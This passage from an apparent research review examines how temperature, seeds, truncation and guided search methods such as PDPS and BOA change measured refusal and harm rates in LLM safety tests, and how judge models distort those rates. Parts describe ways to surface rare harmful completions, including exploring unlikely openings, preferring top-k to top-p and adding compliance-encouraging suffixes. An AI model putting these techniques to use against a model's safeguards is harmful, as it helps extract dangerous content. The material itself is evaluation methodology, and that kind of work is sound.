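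Raising the temperature can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. XSTest includes harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Qwen3.8-27B answered 94.4% of these harmless prompts under greedy decoding and 82.8% at *T* = 2. Incoherent text can explain at most 7.2 percentage points of the drop, so at least 4 points came from new refusals.

Howard and colleagues measured harm directly only for prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. At *T* = 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of the responses to these prompts were harmful. This is reassuring about requests the model already handles well, but they did not directly measure harm for prompts the model had refused, where a change in behaviour is most likely to cause harm. Their results are therefore strong evidence that refusals become less consistent at high temperatures, but only indirect evidence about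 how much harm results.

### Labels that change between seeds

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often responses to the same prompt get different labels when only the temperature or seed changes. He sent 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, without truncation. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. The table gives the share of prompts whose five responses at a given temperature didn't all get the same label.

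| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

This flip rate depends on how many responses the tester draws. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, the chance of seeing both a refusal and a compliant response is about 23% with five responses and 64% with 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds therefore aren't comparable. A prompt also counts the same toward the flip rate whether the model complied once and refused four times or the reverse.

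Larsen's stability index measures how large the disagreement is. For each prompt, it is the share of responses that received the most common label:

*SSI* = max(*n*_refuse, *n*_partial, *n*_comply) / *N*

A prompt with 18 refusals and 2 compliant responses scores 0.9 on the index, and Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it scores below 0.8. When calculated from the five responses at a single temperature, the index averaged 0.977 across models at *T* = 0 and 0.942 at *T* = 1. The drop is statistically clear but small, because most prompts received the same label every time.

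A model that always complied would score 1, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models and also had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%.

Full compliance was least common at *T* = 1, at 3.0%, although labels changed most often there. These results are compatible. A model that always complies with 8 prompts in 100 and always refuses the rest has 8% compliance and no flips. If it complies 10% of the time with 30 prompts and never with the others, its compliance is 3%, but about 12 prompts will flip over five responses. Larsen suggests that some output at *T* = 1 was too incoherent to count as compliance. This is possible, but he didn't measure coherence. Some compliant answers may also have become hedged ones, which count as partial compliance.

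The partial label has a large effect on the results. With all 20 responses pooled, 24.9% of prompts flipped on average. The figure drops to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and by more than half, to 11.4%, if it counts as refusal.

Much of the instability also came from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests, about one in eight. He classed 89% of them as unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models complied with copyright requests 46% of the time on average, perhaps because their training didn't clearly treat reproducing text as harmful. These figures are approximate, because together with those for misinformation they imply 132 unstable prompts, while the highest total Larsen reports for any model is about 125. Copyright requests can't explain all the flips. Even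 if all 112 flipped for Llama at *T* = 1, so did about 95 other prompts, or 12% of the rest.

Larsen also estimated how many responses per prompt a tester needs. For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of all five seeds 98.7% of the time at *T* = 0 and 90.3% of the time at *T* = 1. With three responses, agreement at *T* = 1 rose to 94.8%. He recommends one response under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures, and ten when pooling temperatures.

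This advice suits a tester who wants to know what a model usually does, but not one looking for failures, because the majority label can hide them. If a prompt produces compliance in two responses out of five, its majority label is refusal, so a test that reports a refusal counts as correct. The analysis also can't show whether five seeds are enough, because it measures agreement with the result from all five, which is always 100% when the tester uses all five.

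Larsen estimates that a user who keeps retrying would need a median of two attempts to get full compliance, based on the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced it at least once. This estimate leaves out the 87% of combinations that produced no full compliance in 20 responses, some of which would presumably produce it with more attempts.

### Variation at temperature 0

Between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped at *T* = 0, even though greedy decoding should give the same response every time. Larsen found that Llama produced identical text across all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

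The likely cause is floating-point arithmetic on graphics processors. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can depend on which other prompts the software processes at the same time. If two tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and every later token then follows from different text. Howard and colleagues also found that a repeated greedy run opened differently from the original on 23 prompts.

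The judge was another source of variation. Even when all five greedy responses to a prompt were identical, the judge gave them mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, so its own sampling probably contributed. If it was equally inconsistent on Qwen 2.5's other prompts, it alone would account for about 51 of the model's 81 flips at *T* = 0. This estimate is rough because responses that vary may be harder or easier to judge, but the table's low-temperature figures for Qwen 2.5 clearly include variation from the judge as well as the model.

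A tester can estimate this noise by repeating the greedy run and by having the judge label some responses more than once. A change between temperatures means little unless it is larger than the change between two greedy runs. Recording the seed isn't enough to reproduce a result, because the seed doesn't control rounding. The tester also needs to record the software, the hardware and how prompts were grouped, and to save the responses.

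### One response compared with a thousand

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) mainly studied attacks, but they also sent 100 unaltered HarmBench requests to four models. They sampled up to 1,000 responses per request at *T* = 0.7 and *T* = 1, without top-k or top-p. They counted a response as harmful if a judge model scored it above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. At *T* = 0 they reported only one response, since repeating a greedy run would add little.

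| Model | One response, T = 0 | One response, T = 1 | Any of 1,000, T = 0.7 | Any of 1,000, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 61% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 1% | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Circuit Breakers is a defence added to Llama 3 8B by further training. Qi and colleagues trained the "deeply aligned" Llama 2 to return to refusing after it had begun to comply.

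With 1,000 responses, Llama 3.1 8B had a higher harm rate at *T* = 1 than at *T* = 0.7. With one response, greedy decoding gave a higher rate than *T* = 1 (16% versus 12%), but the gap comes from only four prompts, and the average harm score was slightly higher at *T* = 1 (0.15 versus 0.14). Across all their experiments, including the attacks, Beyer and colleagues found average harm rates of 16.4% for greedy responses and 14.1% for single sampled ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results suggest that temperature barely changed the harm rate for single responses.

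Temperature mattered more when many responses were drawn. Raising it from *T* = 0.7 to *T* = 1 increased the at-least-one rate for three of the four models, by 4 to 10 percentage points. The number of responses had a much larger effect. At *T* = 1, Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 12% with one response to 31% with ten, 56% with a hundred and 71% with a thousand.

Beyer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B at temperatures up to 2. The at-least-one rate peaked near *T* = 1, then dropped sharply as the text became incoherent. Without truncation, a very high temperature can make a model appear safer because the model can no longer write a usable answer.

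### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on new data can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether temperature affects fine-tuned models differently. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets with no safety-related questions. They repeated each training run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then sent every saved model the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, at *T* = 0 and at *T* = 0.7 with min-p at 0.1, and counted how many each one fulfilled.

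The Llama-based models fulfilled more requests on average at *T* = 0.7 than at *T* = 0 in every configuration. Temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models. The five seeds are for training runs, so differences between runs at *T* = 0.7 reflect both training and sampling. In the most extreme case, after four passes through one dataset, a Llama-based model's fulfilment rate at *T* = 0.7 ranged from 73% to 82% across the five runs. To isolate the effect of sampling, Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at *T* = 0.7. The results still varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a team that had trained only one model might have reached the opposite conclusion about temperature.

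A model that already fulfils most unsafe requests has few refusals for temperature to change, so these results may not apply to models that usually refuse. It is also unclear how much refusal training the original models had. Fraser and colleagues describe them as instruction-tuned, but the versions they link to don't have "Instruct" in their names, and these developers usually include it in the names of tuned versions. The study's most useful lesson for a red team is that a developer who retrains a model needs to repeat the safety test, ideally on more than one training run.

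### Why the findings differ

The studies' measures can move in different directions for the same model, so the choice of measure can change the conclusion about temperature. In the earlier example, the model refuses 90 of 100 prompts under greedy decoding. At *T* = 1, it responds harmfully to those 90 prompts 4% of the time and to the other 10 prompts 60% of the time. If the probabilities are equal within each group and every harmless response is a refusal, the model keeps 96% of its greedy refusals, its harm rate falls from 10% to 9.6%, and about 26% of prompts flip over five responses.

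Howard and colleagues and Larsen both tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the difference between the models varied greatly between the two studies. At *T* = 1, Howard and colleagues found an any-of-ten rate more than five times as high for Qwen2.5-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B, while Larsen found almost equal flip rates. The set-ups differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Howard and colleagues truncated the distribution, stopped at 128 tokens and looked only at prompts the model had refused, while Larsen sampled without truncation, allowed 512 tokens and included many copyright requests. Comparisons of refusal stability between models should therefore include the sampler and the prompt set.

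Truncation also helps explain why the effect of very high temperatures differs between studies. Beyer and colleagues sampled without truncation, and Llama-3.1-8B became incoherent above *T* = 1. With p-less sampling, a truncation method, the model still gave mostly coherent refusals at *T* = 2. Truncation removes the unlikely tokens that turn text into nonsense, which keeps both harmful and harmless answers coherent at high temperatures. As the temperature increases, the harm rate can rise and then fall without truncation but might keep rising with it, although Howard and colleagues measured lost refusals and not the overall harm rate.

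### What greedy decoding hides

A greedy test doesn't necessarily underestimate the one-shot harm rate. Beyer and colleagues found no clear difference between greedy responses and single sampled ones, and Howard and colleagues found that the refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by only a few points even at *T* = 2. If a model's most likely response to a harmful request is to comply, one greedy response will show this, whereas one sampled response might be a refusal.

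Greedy decoding can't distinguish a prompt the model refuses 99.9% of the time when sampled from one it refuses only 70% of the time. Larsen's 98.7% agreement at *T* = 0 shows that a greedy test is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the test's labels hold at other temperatures. A greedy run is a good baseline and finds a model's most common failures with little compute, but only repeated sampling shows which refusals are fragile.

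Fraser and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model. All the other models tested in these four studies have open weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial products. They also provide little evidence about models that reason before answering, because Howard and colleagues tested without reasoning. Qwen 3 8B reasons by default, and Larsen doesn't say whether he turned this off. If it was on, the 512-token limit may have cut off some responses before the answer, and rounding differences would have had more chances to affect the longer text. A sweep of a reasoning model should therefore allow enough tokens for the full answer and vary the seed for both the reasoning and the answer.

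## Searching for rare unsafe responses on a limited budget

If a model responds harmfully to a prompt once in a thousand samples, a tester needs about 3,000 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, according to the at-least-one formula. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the tester needs about 30,000. These figures are for a single prompt, so testing 100 prompts at the higher rate would take about 300,000 responses.

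Measuring how often a model gives a harmful response takes more samples than finding one such response. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 samples suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate, the tester needs about 100 harmful responses, which would take about 100,000 samples at a rate of 0.1%.

Nearly all the other responses are refusals, which are short and take little compute to generate. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, report an average refusal length of about 23 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 for the 70B version. But the tester also has to judge every response, and after many refusals, another adds almost no information. In slides for a talk on the paper, Lin and colleagues show a prompt for which the first unsafe response appeared at sample 1,431.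 Extra samples also bring diminishing returns. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that a substantial part of the rise in detected failures occurs between a small and a moderate number of samples.

### Dropping refusals before they are finished

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a way to spend less computation on refusals. Their method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), generates many short partial responses, keeps a varied subset, extends those and repeats. It relies on harmful answers differing in meaning from refusals early enough for the tester to discard most refusals unfinished. To produce 16 complete responses of up to 512 tokens, PDPS works through these stages:

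| Stage | Partial responses extended | New tokens for each | Responses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 16 |

The selection step combines a score for quality with a score for difference. The quality of a partial response *s* is the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

*q*(*s*) = *p*(*s*)^(1/|*s*|)

Here |*s*| is the number of tokens, so longer responses don't score lower just for being longer. To measure difference, PDPS averages the model's final-layer internal states over each response and takes the angle between the two averages. It then looks for the subset *A* with the highest value of

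average *q* in *A* + λ · (average angle between pairs in *A*)

Checking every possible subset would take too long, so PDPS adds one response at a time, always the one that raises the score most. This method guarantees at least half of the best possible score.

In a simple example, PDPS has to keep two of four responses. Three are partial refusals with a quality of 0.8, and one is a partial answer with a quality of 0.4. The angle is 0.2 between any two refusals and 1.0 between the answer and any refusal. If λ is 0, PDPS keeps two refusals, because they have the higher average quality. Once λ exceeds 0.25, the answer replaces one of them. Hajra and colleagues set λ to 64, so difference matters far more than quality. This is probably necessary, because stock refusals consist of very likely tokens and therefore get high quality scores. Neither the quality score nor the difference score uses a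 judge of harm. Hajra and colleagues left one out deliberately, since a judge could steer the search away from kinds of failure it doesn't recognise.

The method fails if harmful answers resemble refusals in the model's internal states. Hajra and colleagues plotted 1,024 responses from Llama 2 13B Chat to each of three prompts and found that the unsafe ones mostly formed separate clusters, with some overlap. They acknowledge that this pattern may not hold for models they didn't test.

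### Varied meanings and varied tokens

Temperature, XTC and diverse beam search all change the choice of individual tokens, and Distinct-2 measures variety at a similarly small scale, in word pairs. PDPS selects for differences in meaning between whole responses. These two kinds of variety can move in opposite directions. Among harmful responses from Qwen3-14B to AdvBench prompts, those from PDPS repeated more word pairs than those from independent sampling (Distinct-2 of 0.58 versus 0.64) but differed more in content (average embedding distance of 0.45 versus 0.30). Hajra and colleagues measured this distance with a separate embedding model, so PDPS wasn't scored on the same vectors it uses for selection.

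Some of the extra distance may still come from poor text. At least one of the paper's sample PDPS responses is close to nonsense, and nonsense tends to be far from other text in embedding space.

Diverse beam search had the opposite problem. It mostly produced small variations on the same answer, and a stronger diversity penalty didn't help. On Llama 2 7B Chat, raising the penalty from the default of 1 to 64 lowered the at-least-one rate on AdvBench from 22% to 14%. The average number of non-empty responses out of 64 also fell from about 22 to 11, so even at the default penalty, diverse beam search had far fewer than 64 chances to find a failure.

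### What the PDPS experiments found

Hajra and colleagues first tested ordinary independent sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, using 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. They varied the number of responses at *T* = 1, then varied temperature and top-p separately with 64 responses per prompt. The harm rate rose in all three tests. On AdvBench at *T* = 1, it was 49% with 16 responses, 75% with 64 and 98% with 1,024.

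These rates all measure how often at least one response is harmful, and the temperature curve uses 64 responses per prompt, which greatly magnifies small changes in the one-shot rate. If a higher temperature raised the probability of a harmful response from 0.5% to 2% on every prompt, the chance of at least one in 64 would rise from 27% to 73%. The curve therefore doesn't show that a typical response becomes much more dangerous, and it is compatible with the nearly flat one-shot rate that Chouldechova and colleagues found on Llama 2 13B Chat.

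For the main comparison, Hajra and colleagues ran PDPS on two Llama 2 and two Qwen models with the same four benchmarks. The table gives the at-least-one rate averaged over the 16 model-benchmark pairs.

| Method | 16 complete responses | 64 complete responses | 1,024 complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 45% | 70% | 97% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% | – |
| PDPS | 83% | 96% | – |

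With 64 complete responses, PDPS found failures on almost as many prompts as independent sampling did with 1,024. With few responses, PDPS outperformed the other two methods by 26 to 40 percentage points, which the paper reports as percentages. With 16 responses, for example, the gain over independent sampling was 38 points, a relative increase of more than 80%.

The comparison uses the same number of complete responses for each method, but PDPS requires more computation. Based on the stages above, PDPS generates up to 94,208 tokens to produce 16 complete responses. Independent sampling could produce 184 full-length responses with that many tokens. It reached 70% with 64 responses, so at equal token counts the advantage of PDPS is at most 13 points, not the reported 38. The 38-point advantage is still relevant if people have to read every complete response, or if developers want a small,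 varied set for safety training.

The claim that PDPS needs only 8% to 29% of the computation is based on the time it took to sample 64 complete responses, compared with 1,024 independent ones, on two models. On Qwen3-14B, PDPS took 29% of the time for 512-token responses and 8% for 4,096-token responses. The harm rates come from the 512-token set-up, so 29% is the more relevant figure for that model. On Llama 2 13B Chat, PDPS took between 10% and 17% of the time. The reduction in time would probably be smaller with software that stops generating a response as soon as it ends, since a refusal that finishes within the first 64 tokens would take the same computation under either method.

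PDPS also can't find failures that are too rare to appear in its starting pool. In the main experiments, it sampled at *T* = 1 without truncation, so its partial responses were ordinary samples and PDPS only decided which to complete. On average, it therefore can't find more failures than completing all 1,024 would. It scored higher on three of the 16 combinations, including 81% against 73% for Llama 2 7B Chat on AdvBench, but this must reflect chance or a difference in set-up. On Qwen3-32B, 1,024 independent responses exposed failures on only 56% of AdvBench prompts, and PDPS with 64 complete responses reached 43%. Changing the prompt helped much more with failures this rare than searching the original distribution did. When Hajra and colleagues added a short phrase to each request that encouraged compliance, 64 independent responses reached 99%.

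PDPS didn't find more harmful responses at high temperatures either. On Qwen2.5-7B, its harm rate on AdvBench peaked at *T* = 1 and then fell, which Hajra and colleagues attribute to the text becoming more random. A method that favours unusual responses may be especially likely to keep nonsense.

The absolute rates also call for caution. Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random suffix to every prompt to increase variety, rather than testing the original requests. With 1,024 responses, they found failures on 98% to 100% of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues found failures on 64% of unaltered requests to the same model, even with 10,000 responses. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the suffix may explain only part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra failures found by repeated sampling are real or come partly from incoherent text that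 the judge wrongly labels unsafe, though their manual check suggests that many are real.

### Searching the tree of continuations

Lin and colleagues ask whether any single harmful response has a probability above a chosen threshold for a given model, prompt and sampler, rather than how many samples to draw. They call this the jailbreak oracle problem, and their program for answering it is called BOA.

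The possible responses form a tree. The prompt is the root, each branch is a token that the sampler allows, and each complete path is a response. If top-k keeps ten tokens at every step, there are 10²⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, so BOA has to choose which branches to explore first.

BOA begins with ten ordinary samples, which are enough for prompts where the model often complies. If none is harmful, it starts a guided search. It keeps a queue of partial responses and repeatedly extends the most promising one. To score a partial response, it generates several continuations, has a judge model rate how fully each one answers the request, and averages the ratings. Over the first 20 tokens, BOA picks among the allowed tokens with equal probability, because the most likely openings usually lead to refusals. After that, it uses the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent. Responses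 that look like refusals get a low priority but stay in the queue, since some models refuse and then comply.

Lin and colleagues tested BOA on 128 harmful prompts, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt and roughly each model's default sampler. They gave independent sampling and beam search the same number of tokens as BOA, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on complete responses. The table shows the share of prompts for which each method found a harmful response.

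| Model | Independent sampling | Beam search | BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 3.1% | 7.8% |

BOA found the most failures on every model. Its lead over independent sampling was 16 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and nine on Qwen 3 8B, but only three to five on the other six models.

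The sampler made a much larger difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful responses to over 90% of prompts under top-k with *k* between 5 and 20, compared with 24.2% under the default top-p of 0.9. When the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99%, top-p keeps only that token, while top-k also keeps several alternatives that users would rarely see. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the default sampler, because the search found harmful responses to 30 prompts under other settings but not under the default ones. The difference between the truncation rules could explain this without overfitting.

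### What a negative answer guarantees

When BOA finds a harmful response, it proves that the model can produce that response, as long as the judge labelled it correctly. If it finds none, it has either exhausted every path above the threshold or run out of time. A timeout proves nothing about the unexplored paths. Timeouts were common, ranging from 41% of prompts for Llama 3.1 70B to 70% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the 8B model, BOA completed its search and found nothing harmful on only eight of the 128 prompts.

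Even a completed search gives a narrow guarantee, because the threshold applies to one exact response at a time. A long response has a tiny probability even if it is perfectly typical, so Lin and colleagues let the threshold fall with length:

τ(*n*) = ε · *L*(*n*)

τ is BOA's probability threshold, unrelated to the τ in XTC. *L*(*n*) is the average probability of the first *n* tokens of a sampled response, estimated from harmless prompts, and ε is 0.0001 in the main tests. Lin and colleagues say this value corresponds to "jailbreaks that may appear once every 10,000 generations", but ε compares one response with typical responses and doesn't measure how often harm occurs.

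For example, if *L*(*n*) = 10⁻²⁰, the threshold is 10⁻²⁴. The model could have 10²² different harmful responses of length *n*, each with a probability of 10⁻²⁵. A complete search would find nothing, because none of them reaches the threshold. Yet their combined probability is 0.1%, so a user would get one about once in a thousand attempts.

BOA's pruning rule narrows the guarantee further. It applies the threshold at every length and drops any partial response that falls below it. BOA can therefore drop a response with an unusually unlikely opening, even if the later tokens are predictable enough for the complete response to pass. BOA also approximates top-p by considering only the 512 most likely tokens. It can also miss a harmful response that its judge doesn't recognise as harmful.

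A completed search therefore rules out only responses that stay above the threshold throughout and that the judge would label harmful, and only for one model, prompt and sampler. Lin and colleagues call BOA a falsification tool that gives lower bounds on vulnerability.

### Hit rates and frequency in use

A directed search finds more failures because it doesn't sample responses in proportion to their probability, so its hit rate doesn't estimate how often users would encounter those failures. If 10 of the 64 responses PDPS completes for a prompt are harmful, its hit rate is 16%. But PDPS picked those 64 from 1,024 because they were unusual. If the other 960 would all have been harmless, the estimated one-shot probability of a harmful response is 10/1,024, or about 1%.

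A tester could correct for this selection by also completing a random sample of the discarded partial responses. If one of 96 sampled responses was harmful, the tester would estimate ten failures among all 960 discarded ones, and the one-shot estimate would be 20/1,024, or about 2%. The estimate would be imprecise with so few failures, but the tester wouldn't have to assume that everything PDPS discarded was safe.

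Importance sampling is a more general correction. The tester samples from a second distribution *q*, called the proposal, in which harmful responses are more common, and then gives each response a weight to undo the change. With *k* responses *y_i* to prompt *x*, the estimate used by Angell and colleagues is

(1/*k*) Σ_i [*p*(*y_i* | *x*) / *q*(*y_i* | *x*)] · *h*(*y_i*)

where *p* is the distribution users would meet and *h* is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If a particular harmful response has a probability of 0.1% under *p* and 50% under *q*, its weight is 0.002. It makes up half the sample, so the estimate comes out at 0.1%.

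This requires the probability of every sampled response under both distributions, including the effects of temperature and truncation. The proposal must also be able to produce every harmful response that users could get. Finally, the weights must not vary too much. Each weight is a product over all the tokens in a response, so a 2% difference at each of 300 tokens multiplies it by about 380. If a few responses have very large weights, the estimate depends on whether the sample includes them.

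Angell and colleagues build their proposals by partly removing an internal feature that makes the model refuse. To limit the importance weights, they mix the altered model's probabilities with the original's, or return to the original model after the first few tokens, so that the two distributions match from then on. They choose the settings on 10% of the prompts and use them for the rest. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also report probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which are too low to check by ordinary sampling. The method needs access to the model's weights, so someone testing through a commercial interface can't use it.

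XTC with ρ = 1 can't serve as the proposal for ordinary sampling at *T* = 1, because it would miss every harmful response that needs a token XTC removes. A ρ below 1 avoids this, but at ρ = 0.5 a response's importance weight doubles with each token that XTC could have removed, so twenty such tokens multiply it by about a million. Limiting XTC to the first few tokens would keep the weights manageable, though nobody appears to have tested this.

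Some methods estimate how often rare failures occur without changing how the model samples. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* estimates the success rate after many attempts by modeling how the unknown success probability varies from prompt to prompt. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a set of test requests to the much larger number a deployed model would receive, which works only if the test requests resemble those in deployment.

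Other methods look for rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling to estimate how often randomly chosen inputs make a small model produce a particular output. A low probability means few inputs trigger the output, though the model may still produce it every time it receives one of them.

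## Scoring responses and comparing samplers fairly

Every harm rate depends on a judge that decides which responses are harmful, and judges make mistakes. Those mistakes distort a comparison between samplers mainly when they are more common under one sampler than another, which can happen because the sampler changes the text the judge reads. A high temperature or XTC can produce unusual openings and broken sentences, and a judge that handles ordinary refusals well may mislabel responses that contain them. The measured harm rate can then rise even though the model gives no more harmful help than before.

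### How judge errors enter the harm rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If α is the true one-shot harm rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge has a TPR of 0.9. The harmful responses contribute 1.8 percentage points to the measured rate. If the FPR is 0.03, false alarms add another 2.9 points, so the measured rate is 4.7%. Now suppose a different sampler garbles some of the text and the FPR rises to 0.08. The measured rate doubles to 9.6%, even though the true rate is still 2%.

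When 2% of responses are harmful, the false positive rate (FPR) affects the measured harm rate far more than the true positive rate (TPR) does. A one-point change in the FPR shifts the measured rate by 0.98 points, while the same change in the TPR shifts it by 0.02 points.

Repeated sampling magnifies the effect of the judge's false positives. If errors are independent and equally likely on every prompt, an FPR of 0.03 means that 50 harmless responses to one prompt will include at least one false alarm 78% of the time. A model that never produced anything harmful would then have a measured at-least-one harm rate of about 78%. Requiring two flagged responses before a prompt counts as a failure would lower that rate only to about 44%. If the judge instead mislabelled every response to 3% of the prompts and none to the others, the at-least-one rate would be 3%.

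Harm rates measured under two samplers may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both respond harmfully half the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured harm rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second. The same could happen to one model under two samplers.

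### Errors in real judges

The judge in Huang and colleagues' 2023 study of decoding settings labelled as harmful some responses that contained only a marker for an unknown token or the end of the text. Huang and colleagues noticed this and filtered those responses out. Chouldechova and colleagues recount this case and also cite a report that judges often mislabelled Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely mislabelled other models' safe responses this way.

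*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on a larger scale. It runs several attacks on four open models and uses a judge called StrongREJECT to pick out responses that look harmful. Human labellers checked 6,642 of these and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts are clear.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. False alarms especially inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

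These results are good evidence that a judge's published accuracy may not carry over to unusual text. They don't show that judges are nearly useless in an ordinary safety test. StrongREJECT had scored every response in the data as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the data lacked the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test and are the easiest to label. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had scored as harmless, so the data can't show how many harmful responses it missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also cites a finding that adding an apology to the start of a response could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. XTC changes how responses start, so it might change some labels even where the rest of the response is the same.

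Two judges can also disagree about ordinary text. Larsen had both Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label 35,005 responses as refusing, partly complying or complying. They agreed on 89.1%, which sounds high, but most of the responses were refusals. Two judges who assigned labels at random, each using the labels as often as these two did, would have agreed on 71%. Cohen's κ adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

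A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.62 is well short of full agreement. Claude labelled 940 responses as complying that Llama had labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened only six times. Claude found full compliance in 8.3% of the responses and Llama in 5.6%. Switching from Llama to Claude would have raised the measured compliance rate by about half, a bigger change than many of the sampler effects that testers want to measure. Larsen had no human labels, so the comparison can't show which judge was more accurate.

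A judge can give the same response different labels on different runs. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, describe a plain refusal that their judge, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, labelled safe about 80% of the time, controversial 10% and unsafe 10%. They therefore took the majority of nine labels for each response. If the nine labels are independent, this reduces the chance of wrongly labelling such a refusal unsafe from 10% to less than 0.1%, but it doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

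Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, varied the judge's instructions instead. GPT-4o labelled each response under three differently worded prompts, and three of the researchers settled any disagreement. The labels from the three prompts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' κ (a version of κ for more than two raters) of about 0.88, which suggests that the wording mattered little. But GPT-4o produced all three sets of labels, so any error it makes regardless of wording would also raise agreement. The researchers also compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 300 outputs, which can reveal such errors.

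### Correcting the measured rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the earlier formula for α gives a corrected harm rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it in this form to estimate failure rates. The tester estimates the TPR and FPR from responses that people have also labelled. In the example, (9.6% − 8%) / (0.9 − 0.08) is about 2%, which is the true rate.

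This correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on the sampler under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge behaves identically on all of them. Suppose a tester measures an FPR of 0.03 at *T* = 1 and applies it to the other sampler's garbled text, where the true FPR is 0.08. The corrected harm rates are 2% for *T* = 1 and 7.6% for the other sampler. Using the wrong sampler's error rates can therefore be worse than not correcting at all, since here it makes the second sampler look nearly four times as harmful as the first, up from twice as harmful before correction.

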